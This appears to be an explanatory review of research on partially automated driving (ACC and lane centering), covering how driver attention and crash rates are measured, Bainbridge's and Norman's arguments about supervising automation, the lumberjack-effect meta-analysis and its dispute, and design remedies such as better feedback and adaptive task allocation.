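# Evidence that partial automation can preserve attention and improve safety

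## What partial automation is and how attention and safety are measured

Partial automation performs part of a task continuously while a person supervises it and must take over when needed. Airline pilots have used autopilots this way for decades. For most people, the familiar example is a car that steers and keeps its own speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reports that more than half of new vehicle series offered partial automation in 2023, as an option or as standard. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is dangerous, partly over facts and partly because they compare or measure different things under the same name.

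### Continuous support and brief intervention

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane centering makes constant, small steering adjustments to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both work for as long as the driver leaves them on, which may be an hour or more on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes only when a frontal crash is imminent, and lane departure prevention briefly steers or brakes only when the car drifts out of its lane.

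Lane centering steers all the time, while lane departure prevention steers only to stop the car from leaving its lane. The two are easy to confuse because their names overlap. Lane departure prevention is also called "lane keeping assistance", but *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase for lane centering.

This matters because only continuous support changes the driver's job. A driver with AEB still does all the driving, while one with ACC and lane centering hands over the pedals and most of the steering and must monitor the systems instead. Aircraft and trains have counterparts to AEB, called protective automation here, that monitor the human operator and intervene when the operator makes an error.

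### The SAE levels

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. The document classifies driving automation by which tasks the driver and the system each perform.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits |
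|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who must respond when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

ACC alone is Level 1. ACC and lane centering together make Level 2, which is what "partial automation" means for cars. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must stay ready for a request to take over. At Level 4 the people aboard are passengers, though the system works only within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. Waymo's driverless cars are the current example, as Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, explains for general readers. (Level 5 would remove the limits.)

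At Level 2, the driver has several duties at all times. The driver must do whatever part of the driving the system does not, mainly noticing and responding to other road users and obstacles. The driver must also supervise the system and intervene as necessary, judge when it is appropriate to have it on, and take over all of the driving immediately whenever required.

The manufacturer assigns a level based on the system's design, not on how drivers behave. SAE International says that a person who stops looking at the road with ACC on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The argument over Level 2 is about whether drivers actually watch the road, so pointing out that they are supposed to does not defend it. The level also depends on which features are on at the time. A car on the motorway may have been at Level 0 on the slip road and at Level 1 for its first few minutes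 in traffic. AEB has no level because the standard excludes systems that intervene only momentarily.

### Two claims

"Partial automation is dangerous" can mean that drivers crash more often when they supervise ACC and lane centering than when they drive themselves, over the same distance on the same roads. It can also mean that a supervised Level 2 car crashes more often than a fully automated Level 4 car with nobody supervising it. The worry behind both claims is that supervising for a long time makes drivers less aware of the road and slower to retake control, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues.

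Evidence that partial automation is worse than full automation does not show that it is worse than manual driving, or vice versa. Suppose that over some distance manual driving led to ten crashes, partial automation to eight and full automation to three. Partial automation would then be safer than manual driving but more dangerous than full automation. If the figures were ten, twelve and fifteen, both comparisons would reverse. If partial automation is worse than manual driving, drivers should leave it off. If it is only worse than full automation, drivers whose cars are not fully automated have no reason to turn it off.

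Each comparison also needs a fair baseline. Level 0 includes cars with AEB and lane departure prevention, because those systems don't change the driver's role. To measure what ACC and lane centering add, researchers should compare the same car with those two features on and off, keeping the emergency systems active throughout. A comparison with an older car that has none of the four systems would credit partial automation with preventing crashes that AEB prevented. Cicchino examined whether partial automation reduces crashes beyond what AEB and lane departure prevention already achieve.

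Partial automation is harder to compare fairly with full automation, because a Level 2 car on a motorway and a driverless taxi in a city centre meet different hazards. SAE International states that its level numbers do not imply Level 4 is "better" than Level 2, so the numbering doesn't settle the comparison. The attention studies described below all compare partial automation with manual driving, so they provide no evidence about how it compares with full automation.

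### What attention studies measure

Some of these studies use simulators, where researchers can stage hazards that would be too dangerous on a public road. Others are experiments on real roads, with a researcher in the car. In naturalistic driving studies, cameras and sensors record ordinary driving for days, months or even years, with no researcher in the car and no instructions to the driver (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*).

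**Glances.** For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each, on behalf of the US road safety agency. Trained staff coded where the driver was looking in sampled 15-second clips, and the team calculated the share of time with eyes off the road and the share of off-road glances longer than two seconds. (Fridman and colleagues used computer vision for the coding, which makes it possible to follow glances through whole trips.) The coding rules affect the results. Mirrors counted as on-road and the instrument panel as off-road, even though drivers look at the panel to check whether lane centering is still working. In clips where drivers were only driving, long off-road glances were more frequent with both systems on, and eight glances at the instrument panel accounted for the entire difference.

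A secondary task is anything a driver does that is not driving. Russell and colleagues found one in about 62 percent of their clips, compared with 52 percent in an earlier American study that used six-second clips. When they cut their own clips to six seconds, the figure fell to 53 percent. The most common task was interacting with a passenger. A raw count that includes both conversation and texting is weak evidence of danger. It is more useful to check whether the mix of tasks changes when the automation is on.

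**Response times.** The cars in the same study alerted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. In the 118 sampled alerts where the driver's hands were off the wheel, the average time to a first reaction was 0.94 seconds among those who reacted, and the average time to a hand on the wheel was 1.79 seconds among those who put one there. Both times are measured from the alert, so they don't show how fast a driver would notice a problem that the car had missed. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a harsher test, in which 32 people in a simulator reached a curve that their Level 2 system couldn't handle. All 32 crossed into the oncoming lane. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, which included the time they took to get their hands back to the wheel.

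**Heart and brain activity.** These measures are meant to capture the driver's state and do not depend on events on the road. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) used heart rate as a sign of arousal and heart rate variability as a sign of mental demand. Heart rate variability is how much the time between beats changes, and it falls as demand rises. They added a detection response task, in which a small motor on the arm vibrates every three to five seconds and the driver presses a button as fast as possible. Slower presses indicate either higher mental demand or drowsiness, and the task alone cannot distinguish the two. Across 71 drivers on real motorways, all new to partial automation, none of the three measures differed between manual and partially automated driving.

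*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) recorded brain activity with EEG and the percentage of time the eyes were closed while 28 people did two one-hour drives in a simulator. Eye closure and power in certain EEG frequency bands, which is associated with fatigue, were both higher under partial automation, and both rose with time in either condition. The two studies have opposite results, but they differ in setting, length of drive and instruments, so it would be rash to generalize from either.

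**Response to hazards** is the measure closest to the driver's job. Lee and colleagues had 48 people drive in a simulated city where pedestrians stepped out and cars turned across their path. They recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard and when they first braked or steered. For the hazards that became real, drivers looked just as early under Level 2 as when driving themselves, but they acted roughly 0.6 to 1 second later. Eye tracking alone would have missed this difference. Part of the delay may be due to reluctance to intervene rather than inattention, because touching the brake switched the automation off and the driver then had to turn it on again. A driver in full control can ease off early without that inconvenience.

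### Why none of these is a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Attention measures describe the driver, and automation changes how the driver's attention affects the risk of a crash. *Adaptive automation* cites a naturalistic study in which more time with eyes off the road was associated with less steady lane keeping. With lane centering on, the car holds its lane whether or not the driver is looking, so the same glance no longer carries the same risk. ACC can also give drivers more time to react. Cicchino lists trials in which it lengthened the gap to the car ahead and reduced tailgating, and a driver with a longer gap can react later and still stop. Attention and crashes could therefore both fall. An attentive driver may also still crash if a system fails with too little warning.

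Researchers rely on indirect measures because crashes are rare. Russell and colleagues recorded five crashes in 216,585 miles, all of them minor, and both systems had been active in only one. They added 66 near-crashes, for a total of 71 safety-critical events. This enlarges the sample but assumes that near-crashes and crashes have the same causes. Calculating a usable crash rate requires police or insurance records for whole fleets, statistically adjusted for who was driving and where.

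### Equipped and engaged

Fleet records usually show whether a car was equipped with a system, but seldom whether the system was engaged, meaning switched on and working. Cicchino could tell from vehicle identification numbers which Nissans and BMWs had partial automation, but not how often drivers used it or whether it was on at the time of a crash. The difference between equipped and engaged is small for AEB, which is normally on for every trip, but large for partial automation. Drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues had both systems on for about a third of their miles. If a system cut crashes by 30 percent while it was on, but was on for only a third of the miles, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only about 10 percent, even if those miles were as risky as the rest.

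People who pay for the option may also drive differently, or have cars that differ in other ways. Cicchino checked for this by looking at roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer crashes on motorways than those with only the emergency systems, but they also had fewer on the slow roads, which makes it doubtful that the automation was the reason.

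Data on engaged systems avoid that problem but have another, because drivers choose when to engage them and do so mostly on motorways, which are already safer. Cicchino reports that interstates carried 26 percent of American miles in 2021 but had only 10 percent of crashes, roughly a third of the crash rate on other roads. Even a system with no effect would look excellent if its motorway miles were compared with all miles on all roads. Russell and colleagues found 0.18 safety-critical events per thousand miles with both systems on and 0.49 with neither on, which looks like a large benefit. But when the miles with neither on are limited to speeds above 40 mph, where drivers could have used the systems, the rate drops from 0.49 to 0.16 and the apparent benefit disappears.

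Even "engaged at the time of the crash" needs a definition. In the one crash with both systems active, the driver tried to enter a bus-only lane and hit the toll gate at low speed. The driver braked just before impact, and braking overrides the automation. Whether this counts as a crash under partial automation therefore depends on how many seconds before impact the definition covers.

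## The argument that partial automation is dangerous in general

The argument was first made about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where automatic controls ran the process and human operators stood by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators must watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both tasks.

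Norman (2016), in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, applied this to cars, introducing a paper of the same title that Norman, a design researcher, had written with Stephen Casner of NASA and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. Norman holds that the most dangerous part of the move from manual to full automation comes when the job is mostly automated, and that cars had reached that point by 2016. The argument runs as follows:

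1. People are bad at monitoring a system that rarely needs them.
2. The more reliable the system is, the less they monitor it and the less they practise doing the task themselves.
3. The situations in which the system does need them are the hardest ones.
4. So an unprepared person has to deal with its failures.

The argument looks general because none of its premises refers to a particular machine. How general it is depends on whether each premise describes people or designs that could be different.

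### People monitor quiet systems poorly

Bainbridge relied on the psychologist Mackworth's vigilance experiments. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes one in which radar operators spent two hours looking for errors in the sweep of a rigged clock. Their accuracy fell steeply after 30 minutes, and in later versions of the experiment accuracy declined after only 15. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An automatic alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

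This premise about human nature covers only sources of information "on which very little happens", and a motorway full of traffic is not obviously one of them. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances as mixed.

Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, even a fully attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task". The problem applies less to lane centering, because any competent driver can see whether the car is in its lane.

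### Reliable systems get less attention and leave less practice

Bainbridge argued that operators will not effectively monitor automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Casner told Scientific American that airline pilots had reported the same difficulty to NASA: "If you're sitting there watching the system and it's doing great, it's very tiring."

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation "misuse" and said it can lead to failures of monitoring. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Parasuraman and Riley say that monitoring is affected by the operator's workload and by how conspicuously the automation displays its state, as well as by its reliability. The designer controls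 the display. People can also trust automation too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called "disuse" and blamed mostly on false alarms. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers.

Hutchins expects inattention in cars for a different reason. Drivers already eat, put on makeup and talk on the phone, and Hutchins told Scientific American that they will buy self-driving cars so they can do more of this. His prediction is about what buyers want, so it could be right even if people were excellent at monitoring automation.

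Without practice, operators' physical skills and their knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. People learn how the plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

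Skills fade without practice, but how much practice people get depends on the system and the employer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Drivers who use ACC and lane centering as sparingly as those in the study by Russell and colleagues already get regular practice driving by hand. The loss of skill is therefore a weaker argument against today's partially automated cars than against a plant that runs automatically for months.

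### The person gets the hardest cases

Automation fails when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. The operator also starts without an up-to-date picture of the situation, because a sudden takeover from an automatic system leaves no time to build one. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

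Drivers may have almost no time to take over. At 60 mph a car covers about 90 feet in a second. Norman says a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, and in that time the car travels about 900 feet. Airline pilots can take minutes, but at cruising altitude they are five or six miles up and have that much time. Norman therefore calls it "very misguided" to require drivers of automated vehicles to be ready to take over.

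Norman's figure of ten seconds is much longer than the delays of roughly a second that Russell and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured. However, those drivers were responding to an alert or a visible hazard, while Norman's figure includes the time it takes to work out that something is wrong. Ten seconds may be realistic when a fault is confusing, but it is probably too pessimistic when a pedestrian steps into the road.

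This premise is largely about design, because designers decide which cases to leave to the person, how early the system warns, and whether a fault is easy to see. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Bainbridge did not want to rely on a person for failures that develop within seconds and without warning. In Bainbridge's view, such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it. Applied to fast traffic, this is the most demanding version of the argument, because it makes the driver's attentiveness irrelevant.

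The researchers who developed this argument were less absolute than its general form suggests. Bainbridge proposed remedies and said that the right ones would depend on how fast the process changes, how often it fails and how cheaply it can be shut down. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) proposed minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars, which would make little sense if no driver could supervise one safely.

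### From bad takeovers to more crashes

Even if all the premises are true, it does not follow that partial automation causes more crashes than manual driving. The premises are about what happens when the automation fails. The number of crashes also depends on how often it fails and how many human errors it prevents the rest of the time.

Suppose that over a million miles a system meets 1,000 situations it can't handle, and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them, causing one crash. An improved system meets only 100 such situations, but its driver pays less attention. If the driver now misses one in 200, crashes fall to half of one per million miles, but if the driver misses one in 50, they rise to two. A tenfold gain in reliability makes the car more dangerous only if drivers become more than ten times as likely to miss a failure. Bainbridge and Norman give good reasons to expect some increase,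 but not to expect one that large. Whether either car is safer than manual driving depends on how often the same driver would have crashed without automation.

Accident stories cannot show whether partial automation is dangerous in general, because they leave out the accidents that automation prevented. They can also be wrong. The 2016 paper described the crash of an Airbus A320 at a French air show in 1988 as a fight for control between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Norman published a correction, adding that the paper's conclusions did not depend on the example.

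### The pooled experiments

The early experiments had mixed results. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when controlling a single thing, but better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

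The main statistical support for the argument is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. It pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes the meta-analysis. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The meta-analysis examined performance while the automation worked, performance after it failed, workload, and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on).

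More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation increased, but less consistently. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. Wickens and colleagues call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

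The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlations there were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though at least two of the six did not measure the latter. ACC and lane centering choose actions and carry them out, so they are past the point where the trade-off was sharpest. Some individual experiments favoured intermediate degrees of automation, but the pooled results showed no degree that avoided the trade-off.

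This is good evidence that people tend to be less prepared for failures when the automation does more. It cannot show how much less prepared they are, because the analysis used only the rank order of the conditions and whether the differences were statistically significant. The analysis also compares people after a failure, so it cannot show how often failures happen or whether the benefits during routine operation outweigh them. The harm may also be reducible. Lecture slides from NASA describe the same trade-off and add that transparency can mitigate it.

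### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in nuclear control rooms, objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of the pooled experiments used students in laboratories. Only four of the 18 tested professionals, with military personnel in two, air traffic controllers in one and airline pilots in one. Most of the correlations in those four were zero. But only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, so the four are better evidence that data on professionals was scarce than that professionals are immune.

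Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload did not change measurably, and neither did the crews' performance when something went wrong.

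Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- What failed was a valve in the plant, while the computer support went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were at the time.
- The operators' own ratings did show more trouble with being "out of the loop" under higher automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
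- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. Support that still works during an emergency may well help, as the autopilot did in the emergencies that Johannsen and Rouse studied. The experiment does suggest that automating a procedure need not stop a trained crew from noticing trouble in the plant, but it offers little evidence about what happens when lane centering stops steering without warning. Failing to find an effect in eight crews is also weak evidence that there is none. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion, while Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real work settings. On this evidence it is open,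 because the trade-off is well supported for novices doing laboratory tasks but researchers have hardly tested it on professionals.

Ordinary drivers do not closely resemble either group. They have far more practice at driving than a student has at a laboratory task, but they usually have no training in supervising automation and no crew to help them.

Jamieson and Skraaning had also questioned whether systems can sensibly be ranked by their amount of automation. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that wrote their policies around fixed levels of automation. Several of the airlines dropped the approach after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not form a single scale. If that is right, "partial automation" covers systems with quite different effects on people, and a general conclusion about all of them is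 likely to be wrong about some.

### What would count against the argument

Evidence that drivers stay attentive would count against the monitoring premise only if the drivers had used a reliable system for long enough to get used to it. According to the argument, attention declines as trust grows, so neither a short study of new users nor a study of a system that drivers must correct every few minutes can refute it. The evidence would also have to show that drivers respond in time, not just that they watch the road.

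To test whether more reliable systems are less safe, researchers would need to compare more and less reliable versions and count the failures that drivers miss per mile. If that number falls as reliability improves, it would be evidence against the claim that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job, even if drivers pay less attention.

An experiment that met the objections of Wickens and colleagues would be a better test of the trade-off. It would use enough experienced people to detect a moderate effect, make the automation itself fail unexpectedly, and measure what participants know about the situation at that moment. If they coped with the failure as well as people using less automation, the lumberjack effect would not apply to them.

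One well-documented design that kept its users attentive over the long term would refute the claim that partial automation is dangerous in general, though it would not show that other designs are safe. The success of automatic emergency braking would not count against the claim, because it is not partial automation.

The most direct evidence against the argument would be a fair comparison in which drivers crashed less with partial automation on than with it off. That would refute the claim that partial automation is more dangerous than manual driving, even if every premise about attention were true. Deaths are rare enough that comparing death rates takes a great deal of driving. Scientific American reported in 2016 that Tesla's Autopilot had covered more than 200 million kilometres without a fatality before a driver died when neither he nor the car braked for a lorry turning across the road.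 Norman puts the American average at roughly one death per 100 million miles, or 160 million kilometres. At that rate, a system no safer than the average car would have about a three in ten chance of covering 200 million kilometres without a death.

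## The arguments that partial automation is safe or can be made safe

People who reject the general argument make two different claims and often don't separate them. One is that the systems now on sale work, because drivers learn their limits, choose when to use them and stay ready to take over. The other is that the outcome depends on design: what is automated, what feedback the person gets, and whether the person checks the machine or the machine checks the person. A study in which drivers of a popular car stopped paying attention would be evidence against the first claim, but it would not refute the second, because a better car might have kept them attentive. Someone can also accept the second claim and think that most cars on sale are badly designed.

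### The claim that current systems work

The vigilance experiments behind the general argument gave people almost nothing to do. Driving with ACC and lane centering is arguably different, because the driver regularly runs into the system's limits, such as worn lane markings or a sharp bend. Drivers who meet these limits are reminded to keep watching and learn where to switch the system off. They also decide when to switch it on. Russell and colleagues found that drivers used the systems sparingly, which is consistent with careful choice but could also mean that they disliked the systems or spent much of their time on unsuitable roads. The best-known evidence that drivers stay ready is a study of Tesla drivers by Fridman and colleagues.

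Learning a system's limits, choosing when to use it and staying ready to take over are separate abilities, and a driver may have one without the others. Someone who knows every place where the system struggles on the way to work can still be surprised when it fails on an unfamiliar road, and someone who uses it only on suitable roads may still not be ready when a lorry turns across the motorway.

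The claim may also hold only for current cars. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, uses the term "automation conundrum" for the loss of awareness that occurs as automation becomes more reliable. If this happens to drivers, they may be attentive now partly because their cars still make frequent mistakes, and evidence from one generation of cars would not carry over to the next.

### Norman's argument about feedback

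Norman, who later warned about partially automated cars, wrote the classic statement of the case for better design. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting, Norman (1989) argued that critics were wrong to blame accidents on "overautomation", and that the machines worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew too little feedback about what they were doing.

Two of the paper's three cases involve an autopilot that masked a growing fault. In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In the other case, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot kept it level. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading, which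 prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and notice that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the plane started to roll.

Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying would be just as automatic. But a first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have found the fault much earlier. Lane centering could similarly hide a slowly deflating tyre by steering a little harder against the pull. By Norman's argument, the remedy would be to keep lane centering but show the driver that the correction was growing.

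The third case involved no automation. A commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, and may have died, during the approach. The first officer said the plane was too low but saw nothing unusual in the captain's silence, because this captain hardly ever replied. United Airlines had run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes the crash to show that people can be out of the loop without any automation. It also weakens the thought experiment, which assumes that human colleagues talk to each other.

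In both autopilot cases the information was available in the cockpit, because the autopilot turned the control wheel. Norman took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the turned wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. Useful feedback therefore has to attract attention without becoming a nuisance, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to achieve this in general. Alarms that sound whenever one instrument crosses a threshold were already too numerous and too unreliable. Warnings for a turned wheel or a leaking tank would be easy to program, but the next fault would be different.

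Norman's paper only partly supports the case for partial automation. It describes the automation of the time as having an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over from people but not enough to handle every abnormality or keep people informed, and it recommends making the machines either less intelligent or more intelligent. Norman later summarized it as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". The two readings are compatible if the danger comes from combining a capable machine with poor feedback. The criticism would not apply to a machine that did the same share of the work and kept the person properly informed, but in 1989 Norman could not cite an example.

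### Billings and human-centred automation

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the design argument into guidance for aircraft makers. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) asked how automation could be as effective a tool as possible for pilots and make flying safer without compromising their authority. Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* how Billings applied the same reasoning to air traffic control. People will ultimately hold the human controller responsible, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for something they do not fully control.

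Under Billings's principles, the operator must be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must be predictable. The automation must also monitor the operator, which reverses the usual arrangement. *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, from a research group at the University of Illinois, describes prototype automation that "looks over the shoulder" of the pilot and steps in when needed. This is in some tension with full human authority, because a system that can step in can also overrule a pilot who is right.

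In the later book, Billings, in *Aviation Automation*, traced the main problems to four properties of the machines:

- complexity
- coupling, which means that a change in one part affects others
- autonomy, which means that the system acts without a specific instruction
- opacity, which means that it does not show what it is doing

Designers can change all four to some extent, and none is simply the share of work the machine does. Two systems that both steer and control speed could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise.

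Billings drew on operating experience with highly automated aircraft, including many incidents and a few serious accidents. This evidence helps identify what goes wrong, but finding out how many accidents the guidelines would prevent would require comparing aircraft that follow them with similar aircraft that do not.

### Experiments on who does what

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a specialized field. They kept the task the same and varied how much control people had. After the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

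Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from working out an answer to passively processing the machine's answer. This weakens Norman's position, because a pilot who receives excellent feedback may still be passive. But it supports the broader design argument, because designers can leave people some decisions to make. The result is harder to apply to lane centering, which takes over a physical skill and does not give the driver answers to assess. A slow navigation decision is also very different from a crash.

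Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a much wider range of arrangements. They divided a task into monitoring the display, proposing options, choosing one and carrying it out, and defined ten levels of automation by assigning each part to the person, the computer or both. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to set priorities.

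Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation "failed" three times at random, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. Five of the ten levels illustrate the results:

| Level | Who proposes options | Who chooses | Who carries out the choice | Result |
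|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many more boxes tackled than by hand; better recovery from failures |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many more boxes tackled than by hand; worse recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed; worse recovery |
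| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding of the task than under manual control |

Having a computer help carry out choices improved routine performance the most, but recovery was worse when the person had no part in carrying them out. Batch processing, where the person decides and the computer acts, had both effects. It is also the closest of the ten to a Level 2 car, whose driver chooses the lane and speed and lets the car hold them. Action support seems to have avoided the trade-off by keeping the person involved in each action. The equivalent in a car would be lane centering that stays on when the driver touches the wheel and lets the driver steer along with it.

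However, the experiment is only loosely comparable to driving. Kaber and Endsley think recovery was slow because students had queued boxes in advance and were attending to future tasks when the automation failed. A driver using lane centering has no such queue. The automation also failed three times in ten minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of trouble-free use.

When the student and the computer both proposed options, overall performance was worse than when either did so alone. Students understood the priorities best when the computer made the choice or shared in it, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. This counts against the idea that involvement brings understanding. But when decision making was automated, students recovered poorly from failures despite their good understanding, which is a reason to measure what people do after a failure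 and not rely on what they know beforehand.

### Giving the task back for a while

Designers can also vary the division of work over time. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes US Navy research on adaptive automation, which can switch itself on or off or change the pilot's part in a task, with or without the pilot's explicit consent. An event in the mission or a measurement of the pilot's performance can trigger the change.

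Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily returning an automated task to manual control could restore monitoring. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while supervising an automated system that checked the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

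During the first 40 minutes with automation, all groups were poor at detecting its failures. They were busy with two other tasks, so boredom like that of Mackworth's radar operators was not the cause. The two groups that then did the engine task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures once it was automated again. Inattention to automation was therefore at least partly reversible without giving up automation permanently.

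The follow-up lasted no more than 40 minutes, so the benefit might fade over a long journey. The experiment also cannot show why the manual period worked. It may have refreshed people's knowledge of the task, reminded them that engines can fail, or just broken the routine, and no comparison group had a different kind of break. Drivers who use automation for only part of a trip already get similar periods of manual control, though not necessarily when their attention is lowest. Returning the steering to a driver who has stopped watching could itself cause an accident, so a car would need a safe way to do it.

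### Four questions that divide the positions

The general argument, the claim that current systems work and the claim that design decides the outcome lead to different expectations on four points.

| Question | Dangerous in general | Current systems work | Depends on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does attention fall in real use? | Yes, and further as trust grows | Not enough to stop drivers responding in time | With some designs |
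| Do crashes fall? | No, missed failures outweigh the benefits | Yes, compared with driving by hand in similar conditions | With some designs |
| Does it matter who is the backup? | Yes, people are poor backups for machines | Less, because drivers are adequate backups | Yes, and designers can choose |
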